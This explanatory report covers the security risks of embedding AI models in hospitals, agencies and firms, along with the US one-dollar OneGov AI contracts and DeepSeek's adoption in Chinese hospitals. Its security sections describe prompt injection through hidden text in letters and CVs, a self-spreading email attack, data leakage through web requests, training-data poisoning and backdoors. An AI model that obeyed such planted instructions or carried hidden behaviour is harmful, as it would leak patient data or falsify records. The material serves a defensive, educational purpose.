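# Security risks of embedding AI models in government, healthcare and corporate systems

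## How an AI model becomes part of an institution, and how it can be compromised

General-purpose AI models can summarise, translate, write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Governments, hospitals and companies increasingly connect them to their own records, mail and software. Low prices are often part of the reason. Some suppliers give their models away or sell them far below the usual rate. For example, AI companies have offered theirs to US federal agencies for a dollar. An *embedded model* is one that an institution has connected to its data, software or routine decisions, as opposed to one that an employee opens in a browser. Embedding makes a model more useful but also gives outsiders a new way into the institution's systems. A model is *compromised* if someone has secretly or improperly changed its behaviour, or if an outsider can steer it against its user.

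### What a model is and where it runs

A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, a very long list of numbers. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain. Nobody writes the rules by hand. Training produces a function that takes a stretch of text, cut into word fragments or *tokens*, and computes how likely each possible next token is:

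P(next token | all the text so far)

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model works only from the text so far, which includes the user's question, the institution's instructions and any document it has to summarise. Many of the security problems arise from putting all of these in the same text.

A *hosted model* runs on its supplier's computers or a cloud company's. The institution sends text over the internet, through a web page or an API (a fixed format for requests from one program to another), and gets text back, but never holds the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an *open-weight model*. Most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data or training code, although people often call these models "open source".

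"Open-weight" describes how a developer released a model, and "hosted" describes where it runs, so a model can be both. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machine. It can also use the same model through the developer's app, in which case its questions go to the developer, as they would with a closed model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that developers who release weights cannot take them back or moderate what people do with them. A supplier that keeps the weights has much more control, because it can withdraw access to the model and moderate its use.

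### One hospital assistant in three stages

Take an invented hospital with 300 beds, whose managers want to spare the doctors some paperwork.

At first the doctors open a chatbot in a browser. One of them asks how to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The model receives only what the doctors type or paste in. Someone who took over a doctor's account could read the old conversations, which may be valuable because doctors in a hurry paste in whole discharge letters. If the managers never approved the tool, this is *shadow AI*, and the hospital may not know which letters have been sent outside it. An attacker who altered the model could also make it recommend a wrong dose, but a doctor would still have to believe the answer and act on it.

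Next, the hospital lets the assistant read patient records, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the doctor's question and adds them to the model's input. A doctor can now ask for a one-page history before a ward round. An attacker, who could previously obtain only what staff had pasted in, could now obtain anything the search program can reach. The assistant also now reads text written by outsiders, such as referral letters and emails from patients. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain that someone who controls such a document can try to make the model summarise wrongly, hide a source from the reader, or leak private data. An assistant that can only put text on a doctor's screen has hardly any way to send data to an attacker,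 but one that can also fetch web pages can leak a record by requesting an address on the attacker's server with the record's contents written into the address.

In the last stage, the assistant acts by sending appointment letters, updating medication lists and ordering blood tests. This makes it an *agent*, meaning that software passes the model's output to a tool, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the process until the task is finished. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises judging the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. In the hospital, that could mean deleting an allergy from a patient's entry or writing to every patient from the hospital's own address. An attack can also spread by itself. Vassilev and colleagues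 describe an email that instructs the model reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, issued guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four other countries. The risks it lists include privilege escalation, in which a program or its attacker gains rights that nobody meant to grant, and gaps in accountability. A hospital can require a doctor to approve each change an agent proposes before it takes effect. This helps as long as doctors read what they approve. People tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and a doctor will probably pay less attention to the fortieth approval of a shift than to the first.

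### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms like these under three headings. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines all three for patient data in *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003). *Confidentiality* means that unauthorised people and programs do not see the information. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority. *Availability* means that authorised people can reach and use it when they need it.

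*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the scheme to AI models. In its examples, an attacker compromises confidentiality by stealing a model's weights, integrity by planting hidden behaviour in the model, and availability by flooding a data centre with requests until it stops responding. Stolen weights mainly hurt the supplier, however, while the hospital's concern is the confidentiality of the text that goes into the model and comes out of it.

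Integrity is difficult to apply to an AI assistant because its legal definition concerns data. Suppose someone has tampered with the assistant so that its summaries leave out a dangerous drug interaction. The records still meet the definition because they are exactly as the doctors wrote them, but the summaries the doctors read are false.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention, while market incentives protect availability, because an outage loses the supplier revenue and annoys its customers. Their point about availability holds for accidents and attacks, but not when a supplier withdraws a model deliberately or on a government's orders, which looks the same to hospital staff as any other outage.

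### Where a fault can lie

To repair a compromised assistant, the hospital has to find out which of five parts of the arrangement went wrong. Only the first is inside the model.

The model's weights may themselves be compromised. *Data poisoning* means planting material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. It is feasible because developers gather training text from all over the web. Vassilev and colleagues describe one method. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A publisher can guard against this by posting a digital fingerprint of the original files for developers to check their downloads against. An attacker with access to the weights can also change them directly, or offer a doctored model for others to build on.

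One possible result is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, such as when the text contains a certain phrase. A *secret loyalty* would go further, as a hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests across many situations, without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne explain why such tampering is hard to find. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, and security tools can flag an instruction that has changed. A poisoned training example leaves no changed instruction to flag, because its effect is mixed into the weights with everything else the model has learned. The hospital could test the assistant on a thousand ordinary cases and see nothing wrong, unless one of them contained the trigger.

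The operator who sets up the assistant writes a *system prompt*, instructions that come before every conversation and define the model's job. An intruder or a careless employee who edits it can change the assistant's behaviour for every doctor at once, for example by adding a line that favours one manufacturer's drugs. This is one of the easiest faults to fix, because the prompt is in plain language and anyone with access can read it and restore the old version.

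The material the model reads is a much harder problem. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in this material, which the model follows as if its user had given them. When the model can take actions, this is also called *agent hijacking*. David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI model to approve it for interview. In the hospital, the equivalent is a referral letter containing an instruction in white type on a white background.

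Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, which lets them keep the two apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It may have learned to give more weight to the system prompt than to a letter, but no hard boundary enforces this tendency. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and puts more trust in limits on what the system can do.

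One such limit, which he takes from an exchange between two software developers, is that a model processing somebody's text should have no more rights than that person has. The rule is attractive, but it would prevent some useful work. For example, the hospital's assistant could not read a referral letter from outside and then book the appointment requested in it.

The fault may also lie in the supplier's accounts and connections. To read the hospital's records, the supplier's software usually holds an *access token*, a digital credential that lets one program use another program's data without a password. A thief who copies the token can fetch the records directly, without touching the model. Customer data leaked in roughly this way through a sales assistant named Drift. US law addresses part of this risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital may let an outside firm handle patient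 data only under a contract or similar arrangement that obliges the firm to protect the data and to report any security incident it becomes aware of. This reporting duty does not cover thefts the firm fails to notice.

Finally, a hosted model poses a risk even without an attacker, because its supplier can change or withdraw it. The supplier may replace the model with a new version that words its summaries differently, retire the version that the hospital tested, or stop serving a country. The supplier can also use this power to repair flaws for every customer at once.

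### What running a model locally changes

A hospital that distrusts its supplier can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Patient data then need not go to the developer, which NTIA mentions as a reason local models can suit healthcare and finance. The developer cannot alter the hospital's copy or take it away, and holds no token that a thief could steal. The model also keeps working when the internet connection fails, which may be reason enough for a clinic with an unreliable connection to run it locally.

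A hospital that downloads an open model gets the same weights the developer released, so if someone poisoned the model before its release, the hospital's copy is poisoned too. Openness helps somewhat because many outside researchers can examine the model, which Bengio and colleagues think makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. If the developer has not released the training data, however, outsiders cannot search it for planted material.

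Prompt injection does not depend on where the model runs either, because a hostile referral letter reaches the model in the same way. Disconnecting the machine from the internet blocks the obvious routes for sending out stolen data, but an assistant that can edit a medication list can still edit it wrongly.

Running the model locally also gives the hospital new work. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI, stresses this weakness. Someone at the hospital has to notice, test and install the new version. If the hospital trains the model further on its own notes, it can unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. The largest open-weight models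 also need substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital without either may end up renting machines from a cloud company, which then holds some of the power that the hospital wanted to keep.

### Four questions for every case

Real cases differ in country, product and kind of damage. Four questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Why did the institution adopt the model, and at what price? A free model may be the only one that a poor clinic can have, and that is a real benefit. A low price can also carry a model past the checks that a large purchase would set off. Once staff have built their work around it, the institution faces *lock-in*: leaving is costly even if the licence cost nothing.

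2. What could the model read, and what could it do? The permissions actually in force decide this, and they may be much wider than the task needs. If the hospital's assistant only ever summarises the records of patients on one ward, but its token opens the whole archive, the archive is what a thief gets.

3. Where did the fault lie? A different model will not cure a stolen token, and new passwords will not cure poisoned weights. The answer also settles who is able to make the repair: the hospital can rewrite its own system prompt this afternoon, but it can only ask a supplier to retrain a model.

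4. How did anyone notice the fault, and how did they reverse it? David C recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts can give them away. Some damage is easy to undo. A hospital can cancel a token or restore a medication list from a backup, but it cannot call back a record that has leaked. Removing the model altogether takes preparation, since someone has to know how the ward wrote its discharge letters before the assistant came.

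## The one-dollar AI contracts of the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and negotiates supply contracts for the rest of the US federal government. In 2025 it started OneGov, a programme in which it agrees one price with a software company on behalf of every agency, whereas previously each agency had negotiated its own. Many OneGov agreements cover ordinary products such as databases and PDF editors at discounts of up to 80%, but the AI companies charged almost nothing.

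On 6 August 2025 GSA announced the first of these deals, which offered any federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations, for $1 for a year. Six days later it announced that Anthropic's Claude would be available at the same price, to Congress and the courts as well as agencies. Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google* reports that Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents later that month. In September GSA added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 42 cents for 18 months. GSA (2025) also announced that agencies with Microsoft's G5 subscription could have the company's assistant, Copilot, free for up to a year.

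GSA said it had kept the deals short so that no single model would dominate, Fortune (2025) reported. But a short deal leaves an agency unsure what it will pay the next year. In its *End of Year OneGov Update*, GSA asked suppliers for offers lasting until at least September 2027, and ideally for the rest of the current administration.

### Per agency or per user

Reports differ on whether an agency paid these sums once or for every employee. GSA's announcements of the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deals all give a price per agency. The programme's online catalogue, GSA's *OneGov IT*, lists Grok at 42 cents per department, agency or bureau, which covers everyone who works there. Gemini's terms were similar. Carahsoft, which resold the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers, set up each agency with 1,000 Gemini users as standard and added more at no charge.

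Some of the confusion comes from GSA's catalogue, which listed ChatGPT at "$1 per user" in spring 2026. By August the catalogue listed ChatGPT at $1 per agency but Claude at $1 per seat, as Leffler and Wang of the software company Datadog noted. Carahsoft, which resells Claude, prices it per organisation on its *OneGov Initiative* page.

The ChatGPT entry was probably a mistake, but Claude may have moved to a price per user towards the end, since *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) also gives $1 per user for the final weeks of the offer. At that price, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $10,000 a year instead of $1, which is still a tiny fraction of the usual price.

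### Orders, access and use

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools. If each order had been for a one-dollar product, the suppliers would have collected about $120 in total.

The 3.4 million figure includes everyone who could log in, whether or not they did. Each order added about 28,000 people on average, because one order can cover a whole agency. OpenAI's own figure may also measure access rather than use. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over a million users across federal, state and local governments, but OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the same million as government employees who "have access". Even if all of them were active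 users in federal agencies, they would make up only about 30% of the people OneGov had reached.

### What GSA hoped to gain

In GSA's September 2026 announcement, Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. This is a sensible reason for a cheap trial, because few officials in 2025 could have known which of their tasks a language model would do well. Some agencies seem to have found good uses. OpenAI reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now produces most first drafts of its literature reviews in under 30 minutes, down from days or months, and that Georgia's tax department cut the time to digitise a form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. OpenAI supplies the tools and chose these success stories, so they aren't evidence of how the tools fared in the average office.

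GSA also wanted to bargain for the whole government at once. Its officials had found agencies paying different prices for identical software. Stanton argues that separate purchases also leave agencies with different terms, which weakens the government's leverage. A central agreement helps small agencies most, because it gives them data-protection terms they might never have obtained alone. OpenAI, for instance, promises not to train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers type in. In early 2026, GSA proposed a standard contract clause on data control and portability, which Lawfare described as an attempt to fill gaps in how the government buys AI.

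By September 2026, GSA claimed that OneGov had saved $1.68 billion, about $1.4 billion of it through AI agreements. The AI savings come to about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees who had access by then. GSA did not explain in its announcement how it calculated the savings, and a discount from the list price saves money only if the agency would otherwise have paid that price. Few agencies would have bought ChatGPT for all their staff in 2025. GSA's forecasts also warrant some caution, since it had projected potential first-year savings of $3.1 billion from the Microsoft agreement alone, nearly twice what it later reported for all of OneGov.

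Shadow AI is a stronger argument for the offers, since staff who have no approved tool may paste government documents into a personal account. In a Thomson Reuters survey published in July 2026, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. When a tool costs $1 a year, an agency has little excuse for leaving its staff without an approved alternative. But the survey came almost a year into the offers, so cheap access had clearly not ended the practice. Access may have reduced it, but the 27% figure cannot show whether it did, because it covers a single point in time and government professionals generally.

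### How a cheap start can weaken the buyer

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, set out the main economic objection in a March 2026 paper. She compares the OneGov prices to a *loss leader*, a product that a shop sells below cost to attract customers who will then buy other things. The low price makes adoption look almost risk-free, but an agency will pay most of a system's lifetime cost later.

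Section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers a related tactic called *buying-in*, which it defines as offering a price below the expected cost while expecting either to raise the contract amount after the award or to win follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The rule doesn't ban low offers, but it directs contracting officers to stop the supplier from recovering its losses through later changes and follow-on contracts, and to seek a price commitment that covers as much of the programme as is practical. The one-dollar offers had no such commitment. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they planned to recover their losses from the same customers, but Tillipman's argument doesn't depend on this, because a buyer can become dependent whatever the seller intended.

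Staff begin by using the model for odd jobs. After some months they have saved prompts, project folders and a routine for the weekly report, and their managers have planned work around the tool. The office may stop training people to do the task the old way, or lose those who knew how. Tillipman thinks the deals may not create much technical lock-in, where an agency cannot move its data or software to another product. She is more worried about behavioural lock-in, where it could move but nobody wants to. At a webinar in August 2026 she said "I would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it.

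Economists describe the effect on price with the idea of a *switching cost*, meaning everything a customer must spend or give up in order to change supplier. Suppose that two models are equally good. An agency that cares only about money will stay with its present supplier as long as

present supplier's price ≤ rival's price + switching cost

If retraining staff and rebuilding their routines would cost an agency $2 million, its supplier can charge up to $2 million more than a rival over the next contract without losing the customer. This switching cost is close to zero when an agency starts using ChatGPT, but it rises throughout the promotional year, and so does the premium the supplier can charge when the year ends.

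An agency therefore has the most bargaining power before it adopts the tool, when it can still leave cheaply. Tillipman writes that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal" and urges them to secure their terms before adoption, including the right to leave with their data, because a supplier has little reason to grant such rights to a customer who can no longer leave. She would require suppliers to commit to a post-promotion price and publish it before they could join OneGov. She would also have agencies limit their pilots and track how dependent they have become.

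In the OneGov catalogue, GSA denies that the programme creates lock-in, arguing that agencies can still choose among products and suppliers still compete for each order. Agencies do have several models to choose from, which matters a good deal for what happened later. But Tillipman's point concerns an agency that has already built its work around one model. The existence of rival products does not lower that agency's switching costs.

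### A bill for 10,000 staff

OpenAI's normal licence fee for government customers is $15 per user per month, with charges for usage on top. The company measures usage in tokens, so a long document costs more than a short question. For an agency with 10,000 staff, the yearly bill is

12 × 10,000 × (licence fee + average monthly usage per user × share of the usage price that the agency pays)

Licences alone for 10,000 staff, at $15 each per month, would cost $1.8 million a year. The promotional price was $1. OpenAI's September 2026 agreement removes the licence fee and halves the usage charge, so the cost now depends on how much staff use the tool. The table shows the cost at two hypothetical levels of usage, $10 and $40 per person per month at full price.

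| Arrangement | Licences | Usage | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, 2025–26 | $1 | core product included | $1, plus any add-ons |
| Normal price, $10 of usage | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |
| New agreement, $10 of usage | $0 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| New agreement, $40 of usage | $0 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |

Agencies could need paid add-ons even during the promotion, because the $1 licence included only 60 days of unlimited use of the most advanced models. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* lists credit packs for those models among the paid extras, along with training and support packages.

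The new agreement is much cheaper than the normal price at the same level of usage, but it is far more expensive than $1, and an agency cannot know its bill in advance. A few people can account for most of the cost. If 500 of the 10,000 staff each use $400 worth a month and the rest use $5 worth, the 500 account for about 80% of the bill. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has warned of this problem, and that the rival firm Gartner says suppliers are not open about how they calculate token use. Agencies can set spending limits, as GSA advises, but a limit that stops the tool in the third week of the month will be unpopular in an office that relies on it.

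### What happened when the offers ran out

In August 2026 three of the offers had only weeks left, and neither GSA nor the suppliers had announced what would replace them. Under the terms of the reseller, Carahsoft, Gemini customers would have to renew at an unstated price per user, and ChatGPT subscriptions would end unless the agency bought a new one. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, had told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1, but expected suppliers to base it on actual usage and to explain it.

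He was right about two of the suppliers. OpenAI moved to usage-based pricing on 1 October under a 27-month agreement with a 50% discount and no minimum order. Anthropic extended its offer by a month and then agreed to a 40% discount, also with no minimum. Google kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer twice. The second extension came two days after the first had lapsed, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The table gives the prices as of 25 November 2026 on *Buy SI*, GSA's buying page for AI ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term).

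| Model | First price, 2025 | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency for a year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Tillipman's prediction that leverage would vanish looks too strong, because a supplier with captive customers would not need to offer them half price for over two years. GSA also obtained some protection in the OpenAI agreement, according to *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a reading of the published terms by the small blog Bot Mutiny. OpenAI must share usage and savings data with GSA, the two sides will review progress after a year, and GSA gets "most-favored" pricing protections, which normally bar a supplier from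 giving comparable customers a better price. A 27-month commitment is also close to what the buying-in rule recommends, although a percentage discount protects the buyer only as long as the supplier does not raise the full price.

The most likely explanation is competition between suppliers. An agency that depends on ChatGPT may find it hard to leave, but GSA, which bargains for the whole government, can still send new customers to Google or xAI for pennies. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be generous. It offered the same terms to every state, local and tribal government, which it says makes about 23 million workers eligible. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) describes a deal the state took in December, with no fee per user and half-price usage, months after a similar one for Claude. The federal discount therefore looks more like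 OpenAI's standard price for the public sector than a concession GSA won.

The timing of the renewals fits Tillipman's account better. Agencies learned OpenAI's new terms three weeks before the old ones expired, and Anthropic's four days before. No large office can test a replacement, retrain its staff and move its files in four days, so an agency that relied on Claude had to accept the new terms or stop using it. Agencies had even less control earlier in the year, when GSA took Claude off its purchasing schedule for about five weeks during the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

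Under usage-based pricing, the supplier can also earn more without raising its price from an agency that has built its work around the model, because the agency's use grows. It will take a year or two of bills to see how much this matters.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

In April 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the OneGov deals with an earlier Microsoft giveaway that has since ended. After a series of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration had asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and gave agencies a free trial of better security features.

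Once an agency had installed the upgrades, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and expensive, so the agency was under most of the pressure when the trial ended. The Department of Defense had resisted the upgrades for years because of their cost. ProPublica found in its original investigation that the department and many civilian agencies began paying for them when the free period ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said that the offer had got the government "hooked on Azure", Microsoft's cloud service. Legal experts told ProPublica that the deals sidestepped, and possibly violated, laws that restrict gifts from contractors and require open competition. Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" had been to support the administration's urgent request to improve security.

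This is the best evidence that a free trial can change what the federal government buys, but the comparison with the one-dollar AI contracts has limits. Microsoft already supplied much of the government's software, and its upgrades were part of systems that agencies could not easily replace. A chat assistant is much easier to replace. The closest parallel in OneGov is probably Microsoft's Copilot offer, because it went to agencies that already had a Microsoft subscription.

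### What a security authorisation covers

A federal agency must also consider whether a cloud service is safe for its data. The Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess a service from scratch. A supplier documents how its service meets a long list of security requirements. These cover, for example, who can log in, how the supplier encrypts data, how quickly it repairs flaws and what it does after a break-in. An outside assessor tests the claims, and FedRAMP reviews the result. Each agency then decides whether to let its staff use the service.

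The requirements have three levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. A service at the High level can hold very sensitive unclassified material, such as law enforcement records.

FedRAMP examines the service around a model much more than the model itself. A service could pass every check and still run a model that is open to prompt injection or has a backdoor in its weights. Authorisation gives an agency some useful assurance that outsiders cannot easily break into the supplier's computers, but it does not show whether the model's answers are trustworthy.

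ProPublica doubts that FedRAMP does even its own job well. FedRAMP had serious reservations about Microsoft's GCC High cloud product but authorised it after five years, in part because it lacked the resources to continue the review. The programme has since shrunk, and says it works with "an absolute minimum of support staff". Suppliers also choose and pay the assessors who test them. This worried FedRAMP enough that it set up a back channel for assessors to raise concerns they had left out of their official reports. GSA denies that the payments create an inherent conflict of interest, and maintains that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight. It also says FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions. That is reasonable for a large department with its own security staff, but a small agency may have nobody who can use the information.

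### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI services to government, challenged the first two OneGov offers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) nine days after the ChatGPT announcement. The GAO audits the government for Congress and also hears disputes about federal contracts. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer.

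According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Ask Sage claimed that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without any federal security authorisation. OpenAI was not then on FedRAMP's public list of services, although it had said in January 2025 that it was working towards authorisation. Chaillan also argued that agencies were getting the commercial versions for a dollar and would have to pay regular fees for the secure ones. This was at least doubtful for Claude, since GSA's announcement included Claude for Government, which GSA described as supporting work at the FedRAMP High level.

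The other complaints were about competition. Ask Sage argued that a $1 price was out of line with commercial practice and would lock agencies in. It also argued that GSA's use of Carahsoft broke with the agency's own strategy of dealing directly with software makers. The company later filed a third protest, against the Gemini offer, as reported in Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). Ask Sage had a commercial interest in these protests, because it could not easily sell its own AI services against products that cost a dollar. That interest is a reason to have someone independent examine the complaints, though it doesn't make them wrong.

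On 18 December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) dismissed protests against the $1 ChatGPT and Claude offers without considering whether the offers were safe or lawful. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) gives the reasoning for ChatGPT. The General Services Administration (GSA) had added the product to Carahsoft's existing contract in June 2024, so the $1 offer only changed a price list. GAO reviews the award of contracts and generally does not review later changes. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract may protest on that ground. Ask Sage sold its own products through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier to the contractor and not a bidder.

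In a statement quoted in Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025), Chaillan called this a failure of accountability. GAO was applying established rules, but the effect is strange, because GSA could make a new class of technology available to millions of employees by changing a price, and the competitor with the most obvious grievance had no right to object. GSA notes in its catalogue that agencies must still follow the normal ordering rules when they buy from OneGov, but those rules require the least for very small orders, such as a 47-cent purchase.

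### Authorisation and security in late 2026

The security position has improved since the protest. Carahsoft began selling a version of ChatGPT that it described as FedRAMP-authorised, with data stored only in the United States. GSA's current agreement covers ChatGPT models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which implies that agencies can also buy access to models outside them. Carahsoft lists Claude for Government as compliant with the FedRAMP High level, but the original $1 offer also included Claude for Enterprise, for which GSA mentioned no authorisation. In the Gemini deal, GSA describes Google's cloud products as "FedRAMP High authorized".

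Grok's authorisation status is the least clear. When GSA announced the 42-cent offer, it described versions aligned with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's security levels as an "upgrade path", so the 42-cent price did not include them. On its buying page in November 2026, GSA requires every cloud supplier to have an authorisation or be "in the process of obtaining" one, but does not give each product's status. A model can therefore be on the government's official list before anyone has finished checking the service that runs it, and agencies have to ask which version they are buying.

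As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a security breach to any of the OneGov AI deals. Concerns about the deals rest on the Microsoft precedent, gaps in the vetting and the general weaknesses of language models. The damage a breach could do depends mostly on what agencies connect to the models, and the suppliers want to provide much more than a chat window. xAI promised engineers to help build Grok into agencies' daily work, Anthropic offered similar technical help, and Perplexity, which sells its AI search tool through OneGov for 25 cents, offers an optional connection to an agency's own systems. Stanton also describes agencies as increasingly integrating AI into their regular operations. GSA's announcements give the number of employees with access and the money saved, but not which agency databases the models can now read.

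## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals could get an AI model for free and keep a copy, while American agencies paid a dollar for models that stayed on their suppliers' computers. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that hospitals could modify and use commercially. On 10 February the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University became the first hospital known to have used a DeepSeek model.

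By early March, at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and decision support, according to *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (Shen). The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May, and *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou) reports over 830 hospitals by June. The June figure comes mainly from the hospitals' own news releases, so it counts hospitals that announced a DeepSeek installation, whether or not they relied on it.

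### The cost of a free model

R1 is free to download, but a hospital needs a powerful computer to run it. The full model's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, fill about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a single graphics card holds. DeepSeek also released smaller *distilled* models, which learned to imitate the large one. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate what each size costs to run.

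| Number of weights | Cost per year in yuan | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50,000–100,000 | $7,000–14,000 |
| 32 billion | 100,000–300,000 | $14,000–42,000 |
| 70 billion | 400,000–1 million | $56,000–140,000 |
| 671 billion | 2 million or more | $280,000 or more |

Lv and colleagues estimate that the full model needs 160 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is probably too low. This much memory would be enough only if the hospital compressed each weight to less than two bits.

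Of China's 20 top-ranked hospitals, 14 said they had DeepSeek running on their own premises by 20 March 2025, and none said it relied on a cloud service alone. Five of the 20 reported using the full model. Of ten lower-ranked early adopters, two ran the full model and eight ran only smaller versions. Some of these hospitals had modest aims, such as one in Jinzhou that used its 32-billion-parameter model to handle documents and review contracts. But Rongxian Second People's Hospital, one of the lowest-ranked in the sample, wanted help improving treatment plans.

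Lv and colleagues consider DeepSeek risky for lower-level hospitals, whose data are often poor and whose models have had no medical tuning. They suggest waiting for more mature medical products. Two of them work for Digital Health China Technologies, which develops such products with hospitals and so has an interest in this advice, but the point about tuning is still reasonable.

### Why hospitals wanted it

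Cost and control of data were the main attractions. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), a letter to a surgical journal, named privacy, cost and the difficulty of interpreting a model's answers as the main obstacles to using language models in hospitals, and argued that DeepSeek had made progress on them. Chang, Xu and Wei work in neurosurgery at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which runs the full R1. A hospital that sends records to an outside model may first have to remove everything that identifies the patient. Lv and colleagues give the difficulty of doing this as one reason for local installation, and government policy is another.

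China also has too few doctors in the places that need them most. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a common heart condition. Patients who distrust their local clinic travel to the big city hospitals. Tertiary hospitals, the highest of China's three levels, make up about a tenth of all hospitals but handle half of all admissions.

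In one study in the small city of Luohe, Ernie Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, diagnosed angina and asthma correctly 77% of the time, compared with 25% for local physicians. It also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed inappropriate drugs at high rates. This is good evidence that a model could help with diagnosis in a place like Luohe, but also that it should not be allowed to prescribe.

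The strongest hospitals took up DeepSeek first. Of the 830 hospitals that Wang and Zhou counted, 445 were tertiary. Staff shortages therefore explain only part of the rush, and prestige probably explains some of the rest. Jiang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* how social media pressured hospitals to adopt the model quickly or look backward.

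The state encouraged adoption but did not order it. In November 2024 three health agencies published a guide to 84 possible uses of AI in health care. Wang and Zhou found no basis for the claim, made in some later articles, that the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, had required every tertiary hospital to adopt AI by 2025.

Suppliers of medical AI also use a version of the one-dollar offer. The Wire China reports that they typically give leading hospitals their services for free, then cite these "clients" when selling to hospitals that pay. The free services therefore go to hospitals that need them less than smaller hospitals do, since the smaller ones have falling revenues and cannot easily afford the products.

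### What 100 leading hospitals disclosed

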